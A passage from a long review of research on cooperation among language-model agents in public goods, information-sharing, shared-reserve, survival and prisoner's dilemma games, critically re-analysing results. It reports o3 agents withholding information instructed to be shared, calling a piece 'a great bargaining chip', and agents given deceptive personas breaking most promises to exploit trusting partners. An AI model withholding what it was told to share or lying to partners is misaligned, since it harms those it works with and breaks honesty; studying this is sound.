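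Setting the multiplier to eight would distinguish between the two explanations. With seven players, each token contributed would return 1.14 tokens to its giver, so a selfish agent should contribute everything. If calculation drives the effect, turning on thinking should raise contributions in this game. If thinking lowered them instead, the competitive habit would be the better explanation.

The calculation account also predicts that a model without extended thinking would give less if the prompt stated that each token returns only 0.23, much as stating the limit changed how much GPT-4o-mini caught in the lake game. The most direct test would run one model in both the lake game and a one-shot public goods game, with similar wording and with thinking off and on. It would be evidence against the account if thinking made the model greedier in both games, or more generous in both.

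## Telling unwilling agents from incapable ones

An agent that keeps its tokens in a public goods game may have worked out that giving loses money. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed that reason for not cooperating. Their agents only had to pass on information and lost nothing by doing so. The researchers also automated parts of the exchange to find out where it broke down. Another approach leaves the game unchanged and compares the agents' play with a calculation of what selfish players would do.

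### Sharing that costs nothing

Ten agents running the same model work for an imaginary company for 20 rounds. The company has 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each agent starts with ten that nobody else holds. Every agent always has two tasks, each needing four pieces drawn at random from the 100. A public directory lists who holds what. On its turn, an agent can request pieces, send pieces and submit finished tasks as often as it likes. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy.

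An agent earns $10,000 for submitting a finished task and nothing for sending a piece to another agent. The prompt tells all ten agents to cooperate and to maximize "the system's overall revenue," so an agent that follows its instructions should send everything the others ask for. This is not a social dilemma, because an agent gains nothing by refusing to share. An agent that cares only about its own revenue has no direct reason to share or to refuse.

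To find out how much a group could achieve, Yadav and colleagues replaced the models with a fixed program that requests every missing piece, sends whatever others request and submits each task as soon as it can. An agent moves once per round, so it requests pieces in one round and submits the task in the next. Ten agents with two tasks each can finish 20 tasks every two rounds, or 200 in the whole game. The program averaged 204, the perfect-play ceiling. It exceeded 200 because copies of pieces spread, so an agent sometimes already held all four pieces of a new task.

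Yadav and colleagues then ran each model in three conditions. At baseline, the agents did everything themselves. To test cooperation, the researchers automated the requests. Each round, the harness asked the listed holders for every missing piece, and the agents decided whether to send it. To test competence, the researchers automated fulfilment instead. The harness answered every request truthfully, and the agents only had to ask for the right pieces and submit the tasks.

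| Model | Baseline | Requests automated | Fulfilment automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 78.9% | 99.1% | 89.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.7% | 90.7% | 80.3% |
| o3-mini | 50.4% | 17.2% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 45.8% | 70.5% | 75.5% |
| GPT-5-mini | 38.6% | 18.6% | 95.3% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 30.5% | 86.4% | 25.6% |
| o3 | 16.9% | 15.2% | 94.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 5.8% | 30.1% | 14.4% |

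The figures are completed tasks as a share of the ceiling, averaged over five runs. All eight models date from 2025, and their developers have since released newer ones.

OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash both did badly at baseline, for different reasons. The o3 agents nearly reached the ceiling once the harness answered their requests, so they knew how to ask for pieces and submit tasks. Automating the requests did not help them, so their problem was in sending pieces to others. The Flash agents sent pieces readily when the harness made the requests, and the group finished 176 tasks. Having the harness answer requests did not help them, because they often failed to ask for what they needed. Flash scored higher than o3 at baseline, but the baseline scores alone would not have shown that the two models needed different remedies.

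The ceiling is probably too high for agents that request pieces themselves. The agents move in random order and read messages only on their own turn. Suppose agent A asks B for a piece. If B has already moved, it sees the request in the next round. If it then moves after A, the piece arrives too late for A's next turn. This delay occurs a quarter of the time. If four different agents hold the four pieces, the chance that all four pieces arrive in time is only 46%, and otherwise the task takes a third round.

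Gemini-2.5-Pro's results fit this explanation. Its groups finished 161 tasks at baseline, between 162 and 165 with each of three remedies, and 202 when the harness sent the requests. Much of its apparent 21% shortfall may therefore come from waiting. The delay is far too small to explain o3's result.

### Capability and baseline scores

Yadav and colleagues compared the baseline scores with the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They found a correlation of 0.16 (p = 0.71) and concluded that capability does not predict cooperation. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.6 to 0.8, so the data are compatible with a strong relationship in either direction. Also, Arena ratings measure which answers people prefer, and that may have little to do with managing requests over 20 rounds.

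The difference between o3 and o3-mini is more reliable. The o3-mini groups finished 103 tasks on average and the o3 groups 34, a gap much larger than the variation between runs. Gemini-2.5-Pro also reasons at length before answering and had the best score, so o3's result isn't simply another case of reasoning models contributing less.

### When automated requests make a group worse

When requests were automated, o3-mini's output fell from 103 tasks to 35, and GPT-5-mini's from 79 to 38. Reluctance to share should not cause such a drop on its own, because the agents still had to send pieces and submit tasks, as they did at baseline, and no longer had to ask for pieces.

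Yadav and colleagues classify both models and o3 as mainly having a cooperation problem, and argue that technical limitations cannot explain their low scores when requests were automated. The lay summary of *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* calls such models "unwilling to help". The paper does not explain why two of the three did worse with automated requests than at baseline. An existing unwillingness to share would have lowered their baseline scores too, so the automation must have changed something else.

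The other measures suggest that it made the task harder. GPT-5-mini's agents answered 65% of requests when the harness sent them, up from 45% at baseline, but the group finished half as many tasks. Agents also failed more often to submit their own tasks when they had all four pieces, which withholds nothing from other agents. The share of these ready tasks that they submitted fell from 95% to 71% for GPT-5-mini and from 95% to 61% for o3-mini.

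Having too many requests to handle could explain both changes. At the start, an agent lacks about seven of the eight pieces its two tasks need, so the harness sends at least 70 requests in the first round. It repeats unanswered requests every round, and once copies have spread, it asks every agent that holds the piece. Each agent has to find the open requests in a growing message history, then reply with the exact name of the piece, its value and the right recipient. An agent that loses track would look unwilling, because the condition that automates fulfilment doesn't test whether the agent can send pieces correctly.

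In an appendix on groups of 20 agents, Yadav and colleagues write that agents with more partners "struggle to process requests", but the numbers they cite only weakly support this. Their efficiency figures for 20 agents are completed tasks as a share of the nominal maximum of 400, while those for ten agents are the share of ready tasks that were submitted. If both are calculated as completed tasks over the nominal maximum, o3-mini's efficiency falls from 51% to 47%, rather than from 95% to 47% as printed. DeepSeek-R1's falls further, from 42% to 20%.

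A cleaner test of willingness would have the harness show the agent one request at a time, ask whether to grant it, and send whatever the agent approves. If o3-mini said yes nearly every time, that would mean it fails with automated requests because it can't keep up with them.

### What the agents wrote in private

Every agent had to record private thoughts on each turn. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these notes for phrases about withholding information, gaining leverage or putting the agent's own tasks first. They found such language in 39.3% of o3's notes, 8.1% of GPT-5-mini's and 0.1% of o3-mini's. One o3 agent wrote that a piece "will be a great bargaining chip".

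The o3 notes make deliberate withholding plausible. o3 used market terms about 27 times per 1,000 words, while Gemini-2.5-Pro used them less than once. The o3 count may be somewhat high because the search matched every use of "leverage", including the harmless verb. A note can also rationalize a choice instead of explaining it.

Some of this bargaining may have come from a mistaken belief that sharing a piece of information means losing it. Another o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need". The prompt describes sending as a way to "transfer" information, which is easy to misread in that way. An agent with this belief may be holding back so that it can finish its tasks, which would also serve the group.

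The notes are evidence against unwillingness in o3-mini. Its agents almost never wrote about holding anything back, even though the runs in this analysis averaged only 27 tasks, far below the model's baseline of 103, so they included games that went very badly.

### Which remedy helped which model

The researchers tried three changes to the baseline game. An explicit protocol told agents to request what they need, send what others request and submit at once. A bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared. The third hid public system messages, the agent's own earlier thoughts and the board showing every agent's revenue.

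| Tasks completed | Baseline | Explicit protocol | Sharing bonus | Revenue board hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 161 | 165 | 163 | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 132 | 140 | 126 | 112 |
| o3-mini | 103 | 129 | 123 | 133 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 166 | 137 | 118 |
| GPT-5-mini | 79 | 157 | 137 | 117 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 62 | 75 | 68 | 64 |
| o3 | 34 | 63 | 100 | 42 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12 | 19 | 14 | 25 |

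Yadav and colleagues conclude that protocols help models that lack competence and bonuses help models that lack willingness. The claim about bonuses fits o3 well. A bonus worth a tenth of a task almost tripled its output, so its agents could have cooperated much more than they did without it.

The other results are less clear. Flash has the clearest competence problem, but the protocol added only 13 tasks, which is within the uncertainty of five runs. Among the better-performing models, GPT-5-mini gained the most from the protocol, even though it had scored 95% on the competence test. The paper describes GPT-5-mini's problem as a lack of cooperation when discussing the automated conditions, but as a lack of competence when discussing the remedies. Since the protocol also tells agents to send what others request, an improvement could come from greater competence or greater cooperation.

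If o3-mini had been unwilling to cooperate, paying it a bonus should have helped most. Instead, the bonus helped least and hiding the revenue board helped most, though the three results are close. Yadav and colleagues suggest that comparing revenues made some agents competitive. That is possible, but hiding the board also shortened the prompt, which would help an agent that was struggling with the task.

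Of the three models the paper puts in the cooperation-failure group, only o3 shows consistent evidence of unwillingness. It did well when fulfilment was automated, wrote about bargaining, and responded strongly to payment.

### Calculating what selfish players would do

Researchers can automate half of a game when the exchange has separate steps, such as asking and sending. A fishing decision can't be split this way, because the size of a catch reflects both an agent's arithmetic and its attitude to the others. Researchers can instead calculate how ideal players with a known goal would act, then compare the agents with them.

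Researchers can compare agents' results with two calculated benchmarks. The first is the highest total payoff the group could have achieved, found by having a single planner choose for everybody. The second is the result when each player maximizes only its own payoff, given what the others do. If agents do better for the group than these selfish players, they may care about one another, or they may have made a lucky mistake. If they do equally well, selfishness is enough to explain the result. If they do worse for the group and also end up worse off themselves, selfishness alone does not explain the failure.

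The selfish choice is trivial to calculate in a one-shot public goods game, but calculating it for a renewing resource requires a model of how the stock grows. *Draining the Energy Commons* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the Gordon–Schaefer model, which fisheries economists have relied on since the 1950s.

The biologist Milner Schaefer supplied the growth rule. If *S* is the stock, *K* the most the environment can hold and *r* the growth rate, the stock grows in each period by

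*r* × *S* × (1 − *S*/*K*).

Growth is slow when few fish are left to breed or when the water is crowded. It peaks at *rK*/4, when the stock is at half of capacity. This peak is the maximum sustainable yield, the highest value the sustainability threshold can reach. Growth in GovSim's lake has a similar peak, where 50 tonnes left in the water add 50 more, but it rises and falls linearly.

The economist H. Scott Gordon included the users in his analysis of fisheries. If anyone may fish, new boats keep arriving until the fishery yields no profit for anybody. Gordon assumed that fishers respond to current profit. Later game theorists modeled fishers who also consider future profit, and found that selfish users can preserve a stock if they care enough about the future.

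The continuation weight, γ, measures how much the agents value future payoffs. A payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff now, a payoff two rounds away counts γ² times as much, and so on. At γ = 0.95, a payoff ten rounds away counts 60% as much as the same payoff now, and at γ = 0.90 it counts 35% as much.

### Four households and a shared reserve

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues replaced the fish with electricity. Four agents running the same model each manage a household that has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of spare power by day and needs 10 kWh at night, though it can switch off 3 kWh of that demand. Each has a private battery and can draw on a shared reserve. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh, starts half full and renews by Schaefer's rule. Heavy use and very low levels wear it down and reduce its capacity.

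Every round, an agent decides how much surplus to store, how much to contribute to the reserve, how much demand to switch off and how much to request. If the requests exceed the reserve, every agent gets the same fraction of its request, and expensive power from the grid covers the rest. Each agent has instructions to keep its own supply going "for as long as the run lasts", but none to preserve the reserve or help the others. The agents cannot communicate, and they do not know that the game has 24 rounds.

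Once the private batteries have used up their initial charge, the households together need 11 kWh a night more than they can supply themselves. The researchers kept this demand fixed and varied the growth rate, so demand ranged from 0.8 to 1.2 times the reserve's peak renewal. Another condition combined fast growth with higher demand. They ran each model ten times in each condition, plus ten times with higher reasoning effort, for 180 runs in all.

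The main score is the reserve gap, the reserve's average shortfall below half full, where renewal is fastest. It is 0 if the reserve never ends a night below half full and would be 1 if the reserve were always empty.

| Reserve gap | Demand 0.8 × peak renewal | 1.0 × | 1.1 × | 1.2 × | 1.2 ×, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0 | 0.132 | 0.394 | 0.630 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0 | 0.005 | 0.241 | 0.455 | 0.630 |
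| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0 | 0.355 | 0.576 | 0.717 |
| Calculated selfish play, γ = 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculated selfish play, γ = 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.356 | 0.582 | 0.193 |

All three models kept the reserve healthy as long as renewal could cover their demand, and drew it down when it could not. With demand at 1.2 times peak renewal and low reasoning effort, 29 of 30 runs ended with an effectively empty reserve, and the households bought more than 93% of their grid power in the second half of the game.

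### Why selfishness does not explain the empty reserve

When the households' need is 1.2 times peak renewal, the reserve can supply 9.2 of the 11 kWh they need each night. Ignoring the small effect of wear, they can keep it half full by going without 1.8 kWh a night between them, less than half a kilowatt-hour each. If they drain it, renewal stops and the nightly shortfall becomes about six times as large, because they have to go without all 11 kWh or buy it from the grid.

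A selfish household that looks far enough ahead therefore has its own reason to show restraint. In the calculation, each household minimizes its own grid purchases plus half of the demand it switches off, and the program searches for a set of strategies in which no household can do better by changing only its own. At γ = 0.94 or higher, these households keep the reserve at least half full in all five conditions.

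The language-model agents also had a selfish objective, but they drained the reserve and ended up worse off. If they had pursued that objective with enough foresight and an accurate picture of the game, and had expected the others to do the same, they would have preserved the reserve. Selfishness may still have contributed, since generous agents might have cut back sooner. But this outcome also requires another failure, such as impatience, miscalculation or a wrong guess about the others. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues likewise write that limited planning, poor understanding of renewal and failed coordination could all be responsible.

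The argument depends on γ, the weight given to the future. A γ of 0.95 is equivalent to a one-in-20 chance that each round is the last, and 0.90 to a one-in-ten chance. The agents didn't know how long the game would run, so one that expected it to end soon could reasonably have drained the reserve. The researchers also chose to price switching off demand at half the rate of grid power, and an agent that weighted switching off almost as heavily as paying for grid power would hold back less.

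What agents expect of one another also matters. The calculation finds one stable set of strategies, but there may be others. A distrustful household, like the fishers who expect their neighbours to strip the lake, has less reason to hold back, and these agents had no way to reassure one another.

### Impatient, or not looking ahead at all

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues describe the groups as behaving like "impatient optimisers" because the models' gaps resemble those of selfish players with γ near 0.90. They stress that the phrase describes the results and not anything measured inside the models.

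Grok's results fit a much simpler rule just as well, in which each household stores all its surplus, switches nothing off while the reserve lasts, and requests whatever it still needs that night. With this rule, the published equations give a reserve gap of 0.355 at 1.1 times peak renewal and 0.58 at 1.2 times, with the reserve running out in round 14. Grok's averages were 0.355, 0.576 and round 14.3. The impatient player in the calculation apparently behaves the same as one that considers only the current night, so the match is no evidence that Grok took the future into account.

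No single degree of impatience accounts for the behaviour of either of the other two models, because their gaps in the fast-growth condition are too large. GPT-5.4-mini's gaps in the two ordinary scarcity conditions correspond to a weight between 0.91 and 0.92. Selfish players with those weights would have a gap below 0.05 with fast growth, but GPT-5.4-mini's was 0.630. For Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, the weights that fit its results in the ordinary conditions imply a gap of at most 0.193 with fast growth, but its gap was also 0.630.

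The agents may also have been misinformed. According to the prompt, the reserve gets "more inflow when the reserve has room, none when it is full". That is true in the upper half of its range, but below half full, renewal shrinks as the reserve empties, and an empty reserve does not renew at all. An agent that took the sentence literally would expect a lower reserve to refill faster. It could not learn otherwise from experience, because each prompt contained only the current state. The prompt did include a warning that heavy use lowers future capacity, but the calculated players knew the whole growth rule, so part of the gap between them and the agents could be due to this difference in information.

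Stating the full rule in the prompt would test this, much as supplying the sustainable catch did in GovSim. The existing runs show that one model could do much better with the same description. At 1.2 times peak renewal, higher reasoning effort cut Gemini-3.1-flash-lite's reserve gap from 0.455 to 0.102. It made no significant difference to GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3, which still drained the reserve badly.

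## Removing communication, memory and reasoning one at a time

The households that drained their shared reserve had neither messages nor memory, and the researchers did not test whether adding either would have helped. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) started with agents that could send messages, keep private notes and reason at length, then removed one of these abilities at a time. Removing messages hurt coordination the most.

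### A survival game for three agents

Alem is a survival game in which a forager, a miner and a warrior gather wood and ore, make tools, fight monsters and descend through nine levels. A run can last 10,000 steps. Any agent can attempt any job, but on the hardest setting agents succeed only 10% of the time at jobs reserved for another role.

The game randomly marks some trees, rocks, building sites and monsters as jobs for several agents. Some jobs require two or three agents to stand on different sides of a target and act on the same turn. Others are handovers, in which one agent starts the job and a second must finish it. On the hardest setting, the second agent must do so between three and six steps later.

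Alem tests coordination rather than restraint. It has no stock that a greedy agent can deplete for its own benefit, and only the agents that take part in a joint job receive its reward, so no agent gains by leaving the work to others. A single agent can also do some of the joint jobs for a lower reward, which makes those jobs similar to the Stag Hunt. The results therefore show whether agents can settle who does what and when, but they are only weak evidence about whether agents would take less from a shared stock when they could take more.

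Every turn, the harness gives each agent a fresh prompt with the rules, its surroundings and its last eight observations and actions. The prompt also includes cues, such as a note that a nearby tree needs three agents at once. The agent can broadcast up to 400 characters to its teammates and write up to 1,000 characters in a private scratchpad.

### Separate scores for progress and coordination

Achievements in Alem are worth 376 points, with 217 for ordinary ones, such as making a pickaxe, and 159 for joint jobs. The team earns the points for each achievement once, whichever agent unlocks it. The base score is the fraction of the 217 ordinary points that the team earns, and the coordination score is the fraction of the 159 joint-job points.

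On the hardest setting, with both models' reasoning set to high, teams running GPT-5.4 had a base score of 11.8% (95% interval 8.0 to 15.3) and a coordination score of 4.2% (2.0 to 6.6). Teams running Gemini-3.1-Pro had a base score of 13.8% (11.2 to 16.6) and a coordination score of 17.5% (13.5 to 21.5). The GPT teams earned about 26 points for ordinary achievements and 7 for joint ones, while the Gemini teams earned 30 and 28. Ten runs per model are too few to separate the base scores, but the gap in coordination is far too large to be noise.

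The GPT agents did help one another by trading, and made more trades than the Gemini agents (about 49 per run compared with 29), but they revived fallen teammates half as often. An agent can hand over wood at any distance, but it has to be in the right place for a revival or a joint job. Alem doesn't show whether the GPT agents tried and failed to meet or rarely tried, because it has no equivalent of Yadav's automated requests and fulfilment.

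The base score also depends on more than individual skill. Gemma-4-31B-it, an open model from Google, had a base score of 12.8% playing alone and 7.3% in the complete game, where teammates and joint jobs take up some of its time.

All the scores are low. Three of the paper's authors played one session on the hardest setting and earned 22.1% of all points in 455 steps. Gemini's teams earned 15.4% over runs that could last more than 20 times as long.

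### What each removal cost

Tessera and colleagues ran the ablations on the hardest setting, with the best closed model and the best open one.

| Removed | Gemini, coordination | Gemini, base | Gemma, coordination | Gemma, base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (95% interval) | 17.5% (13.5–21.5) | 13.8% (11.2–16.6) | 8.8% (6.9–10.9) | 7.3% (5.9–8.9) |
| Communication | 5.3% | 11.6% | 3.8% | 8.3% |
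| Scratchpad | 13.1% | 13.6% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Reasoning (only reduced for Gemini) | 9.7% | 10.3% | 5.5% | 4.6% |

The paper shows the intervals for the ablated agents only as error bars, but the intervals for the complete agents give a rough idea of which changes are larger than ordinary variation.

Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell by 12.2 points (70%) and Gemma's by 5.0 points (57%). Both base scores stayed within their original intervals. The agents could still gather and build, but they completed far fewer joint jobs.

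Removing the scratchpad lowered Gemini's coordination score by 4.4 points, just enough to take it outside its original interval, but lowered Gemma's by only 0.2. Tessera and colleagues attribute the difference to how the models used their notes. Three-quarters of Gemini's notes contained words about the future, and 12% laid out a plan turn by turn. Gemma mostly wrote one-line summaries of its position and surroundings, information that the next prompt often repeated anyway. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers proposed it after seeing the scores, and it is based on only two models.

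Reducing reasoning was the only change that lowered both scores for both models, and all four scores fell below their original intervals. Google's service does not let users turn Gemini's reasoning off, so the researchers set it to low. Gemini therefore lost all communication in one test but only some reasoning in the other. Gemma lost each completely in separate tests, and the effects differed by only 1.7 points. Removing communication had the largest measured effect on coordination, but the data don't firmly establish that communication matters more than reasoning.

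### What a single removal can miss

Removing one component can change the others. With less reasoning, Gemini's average message shrank from 132 characters to 53 and its average note from 207 to 69. The share of messages containing an instruction fell from 74% to 39%. Some of the loss attributed to reasoning in the table may therefore come from poorer communication.

Gemma reacted differently to losing reasoning. It wrote longer notes, and the share of notes containing words about plans or the future rose from 37% to 74%. It seems to have moved some of its thinking into the scratchpad, so removing reasoning might have done more harm to an agent without one.

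A component can also seem unnecessary because another one can do the same job. Gemma's notes may have been useless, or the last eight turns in its prompt may have made up for their loss. An experimenter would have to remove both the notes and those turns to find out.

A harder problem arises when one component works only if another is present. The next table gives invented numbers for how many months a lake might last if communication helped only agents that could calculate the sustainable catch.

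| Invented example: months survived, of 12 | No talk | Talk |
|---|---|---|
| Agents cannot calculate the limit | 2 | 2 |
| Agents can calculate the limit | 5 | 12 |

Talking does not help agents that cannot calculate the limit, because they have nothing useful to tell one another. Agents that can calculate but not talk last a little longer, until one of them guesses wrongly about the others. Agents that can do both agree on ten tonnes each and keep to it.

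The complete group loses seven months if only talk is removed and ten if only calculation is removed. These losses add up to 17 months, although the best and worst groups differ by only ten. If the experimenter removes one ability and then the other, the losses add up to ten, but the share attributed to each ability depends on the order.

| Order of removal (invented example) | Months credited to talk | Months credited to calculation |
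|---|---|---|
| Talk, then calculation | 7 | 3 |
| Calculation, then talk | 0 | 10 |
| Average of both orders | 3.5 | 6.5 |

Game theorists call the average in the last row the Shapley value. It divides the ten months without counting any twice, but it doesn't show that seven of them require both abilities, which is the most useful fact in the example.

The opposite error is also possible. Suppose a group with either ability alone sustained the lake for 12 months, while a group with neither sustained it for only two. Removing one ability at a time would make no difference, and a careless reader might conclude that neither mattered.

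Gemini's results in Alem resemble the first example. Its three losses in coordination add up to 24.4 points, more than the 17.5 it could lose, so they cannot all be separate contributions. But with so few runs, random variation could produce an excess this large. Another of Tessera's experiments gives better evidence that the value of communication depends on something else.

In that experiment, the researchers varied how much they told Gemma about working together. One version of the prompt explained survival, crafting and trading but left out the rules for joint jobs and the cues about which targets needed partners. The agents could still send messages, but their coordination score was only 0.7% (interval 0 to 1.7%). Together with the ablation, this covers three of the four combinations of messaging (on or off) and cooperation instructions (included or left out).

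| Gemma's coordination score | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| No joint-job rules or cues | not tested | 0.7% |
| Rules and cues | 3.8% | 8.8% |

The missing score cannot be below zero, so messages added at most about 0.7 points without the rules and cues, compared with 5.0 points with them. The agents evidently needed to know what a joint job required before discussing it could help much. Removing the rules and cues also lowered Gemma's score by 8.1 points, more than removing communication did, so communication had the largest effect only among the three components in the main ablation.

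Testing every combination of messages, notes and reasoning would require eight conditions, and Tessera and colleagues ran four. The other four would take a lot of computing time because the games are long. Twenty runs of one open model at one difficulty took between 10 and 30 hours on three high-end processors.

### What agents put in their messages

The researchers had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, label a sample of about 2,400 messages from complete teams to see what Alem's agents used them for. Of Gemini-3.1-Pro's messages, 41% gave a particular teammate an instruction, 39% referred to a shared target and 36% dealt with timing. The figures for Gemma were 31%, 31% and 22%. Fewer than 2% of either model's messages on the hardest setting contained a question.

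In one early message, a Gemini agent named a tree that needed three agents, gave each teammate a side to stand on, and told everyone to wait until all were ready. Such a message contains nearly all the information a team needs for a joint job. However, the labels cover only teams that had every component, so they don't show which kind of message raised the score.

Unlike agents in Alem, agents in a social dilemma have a reason to break such a plan, so the listener also has to decide whether to believe the speaker.

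### Repairing trust, and exploiting it

Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026), in *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, compared silent and open versions of a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the open version, each agent could send its opponent one sentence per round. Each player earned three points if both cooperated and one if both defected. If only one defected, the defector got five and the other got nothing. Every agent ran Gemma-3-12B-it, a fairly small model from 2025. Games lasted 30 rounds, but the agents did not know the number.

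The harness reversed each chosen action with a probability of 10%, so an agent that saw a defection could not tell whether the other agent had chosen it. Each agent also had a private persona. Neutral agents maximized their payoff, benevolent agents avoided exploiting others, and deceptive agents had instructions to mislead. The researchers ran 15 games for each pairing in each version.

In one silent game between neutral agents, both cooperated until one defected in round six to test the other. It then returned to cooperating just as the other retaliated, and by round 20 both had given up on cooperating. Two neutral agents in an open game also began defecting against each other, but one wrote that it hoped they could "both cooperate moving forward", and they resumed cooperating in the next round.

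Across all the games, neutral agents returned to cooperation after a round of mutual defection 9% of the time without messages (95% interval 5 to 14) and 22% of the time with them (18 to 27). They broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, a smaller share than people did in Ostrom's experiments, so opponents had good reason to believe them. Messages helped these agents recover from errors, but most attempts still failed.

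Deceptive agents broke 84% of their promises. Their messages gave an opponent almost no information about their next move, and the opponent could respond by defecting too. These pairs settled into mutual defection, which left the deceivers poor as well.

Lying benefited agents much more in a game with four players. Each round, an agent either harvested apples or cleaned up waste. Harvesters split the available apples, while cleaners got nothing. Waste grew by eight units a round and each cleaner removed four, so two cleaners could hold it steady. If too much accumulated, the supply of apples shrank and eventually disappeared. Every agent could see the others' past actions, and messages went to the whole group.

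| Group | Odd one out: silent | With talk | Each of the other three: silent | With talk | Group total: silent | With talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One deceptive, three benevolent | 3.76 | 7.13 | 2.14 | 1.38 | 10.18 | 11.27 |
| One deceptive, three neutral | 3.92 | 7.87 | 2.03 | 1.21 | 10.01 | 11.50 |
| One neutral, three benevolent | 4.03 | 1.50 | 1.72 | 2.39 | 9.19 | 8.67 |
| One benevolent, three neutral | 2.03 | 2.17 | 2.45 | 2.07 | 9.38 | 8.38 |

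When agents could talk, a lone deceiver roughly doubled its income, measured in apples per round, while its companions lost more than a third of theirs. Deceivers had publicly promised to clean in about 43% of the rounds in which they harvested. Their companions responded by cleaning in 71% to 78% of rounds, up from 62% to 63% without talk. The companions could not punish the deceiver by refusing to clean, because that would have hurt everyone.

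When the agents could not talk, a single neutral agent among three benevolent ones took more than twice as much as each of the others. When they could talk, it took less. Communication therefore restrained an agent that was merely selfish, although it increased the gains of one that lied.

Groups without a deceiver harvested less in total when they could talk. Tirapongprasert and colleagues attribute this to excessive cleaning, which left apples on the trees. For example, if four agents each independently cleaned in three-quarters of rounds, nobody would harvest in 32% of rounds. An agent that usually harvests prevents this waste, which may be why talk raised the total in groups with a deceiver. A researcher who looked only at the total would miss that talk also let the deceiver exploit the rest of the group.

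The deceivers were following instructions, so these results show what a dishonest agent can do with a message channel, but not how often models lie on their own. They also come from a single small model. Still, they suggest that communication doesn't have a fixed effect on cooperation.

### GovSim without a word exchanged

If talking mainly helps agents agree on a plan, agents that reason better might each arrive at the same plan without talking. *Theory of Scene* tested this in its GovSim runs without communication by changing only the instructions on how to reason. With its built-in thinking mode off, the Qwen3.5 model reasoned only in the fields of a structured reply.

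The paper's own prompt, also called Theory of Scene, has each agent classify the situation before acting. The agent first decides whether the agents already have separate responsibilities or are all working on the same things. It then decides whether each target needs everyone at once, loses its value if several agents claim it, or comes in stages. It uses those answers to work out a division for the whole group and takes its own part. On the lake, this should lead all five agents to split the sustainable catch equally. The prompt does not give the size of that catch, so the agents still have to calculate it.

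The researchers compared this with six other prompts, over 50 games in each of the three stories.

| What the prompt has each agent do | Months survived, of 12 | Total harvest, of a sustainable 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Infer the others' intentions and complement them | 2.0 | 117 |
| Choose the option that stands out | 2.4 | 143 |
| Reason, then act (the standard prompt) | 3.2 | 155 |
| Predict the others and respond | 3.9 | 207 |
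| Test hypotheses about the others' strategies | 5.6 | 262 |
| Reject actions based on arbitrary conventions | 7.1 | 342 |
| Theory of Scene | 10.2 | 400 |

Compared with the standard prompt, Theory of Scene lengthened survival by seven months and raised the harvest by 246 units (95% interval 223 to 269). Thinking about the other agents was less reliable. On the river, agents that inferred one another's intentions lost the resource in the first month of all 50 games. The researchers think this happened because an agent that expects others to harvest heavily has a reason to harvest first.

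Performance still differed between the stories. With Theory of Scene, the lake lasted 11.9 months on average and yielded 550 tonnes. The river lasted 10.1 months and yielded 397 units, and the pasture lasted 8.6 months and yielded 254. With the prompt that rejects arbitrary conventions, the pasture yielded 257 in only six months. The Theory of Scene agents usually took half of what was left, so a depleted pasture never recovered.

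Removing one part of the prompt at a time can also mislead. Dropping the question about responsibilities cut average survival to 7.0 months, and dropping the question about targets cut it to 8.1. But adding both questions to the prompt that asks agents to predict what the others will do raised survival only from 3.9 months to 4.7. The questions helped much more when agents acted directly on their answers than when they used the answers to predict what others would do.

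### How much of talk's work reasoning can do

These Qwen agents lasted longer without messages than the GPT-4o groups in the original GovSim, which could talk and averaged 9.3 months. But the models are about two years apart. *Theory of Scene* shows that the Qwen agents did not need messages to avoid most of their early collapses, but it has no condition with conversation, so whether messages would have helped further is unknown. Running the standard and structured prompts, each with and without conversation, would answer that.

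Cooperating without communication is also easier in the lake game because all five agents see the same stock and hold identical positions, so an equal share is the obvious division. In the paper's second game, two agents that see things differently have ten steps to collect eight targets without exchanging messages. In one version, a target counts only if both agents choose it on the same step. In a mixed version, half the targets require this and half require that only one agent choose them.

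When both agents saw the targets in the same order, agents using Theory of Scene completed at least 99% of both the games in which they had to choose together and the mixed games. When the researchers shuffled one agent's list, they completed 92% of the choose-together games and 81% of the mixed games. With the standard prompt, shuffling reduced completion of the choose-together games from 97% to 1%. Structured reasoning can make up for some differences in what agents see, but a single message naming the target would remove the problem. Reasoning is even less of a substitute for communication when one agent knows something the others cannot observe, as in Yadav's company.

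It also does not protect a group from occasional mistakes. In games extended to 120 rounds, half the pasture runs had ended by round 12 and half the river runs by round 28. The agents typically took the sustainable half for many rounds, then in one round split the entire stock five ways and destroyed it. Talking after the harvest could not have undone that mistake, but an explicit limit from an earlier conversation and kept in each agent's notes might have prevented it.

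Equal shares can also become impossible. With 100 agents on a lake of 100 tonnes, the sustainable share is half a tonne each, but GovSim accepts only whole numbers. At least 50 agents must take nothing for the lake to stay full, so the group needs some way to decide who goes without.

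## The same models under different rules

In most of the experiments so far, researchers wrote the rules. Several newer studies run the same models under different rules, and in some of these studies the agents write the rules themselves.

### Laws written as code

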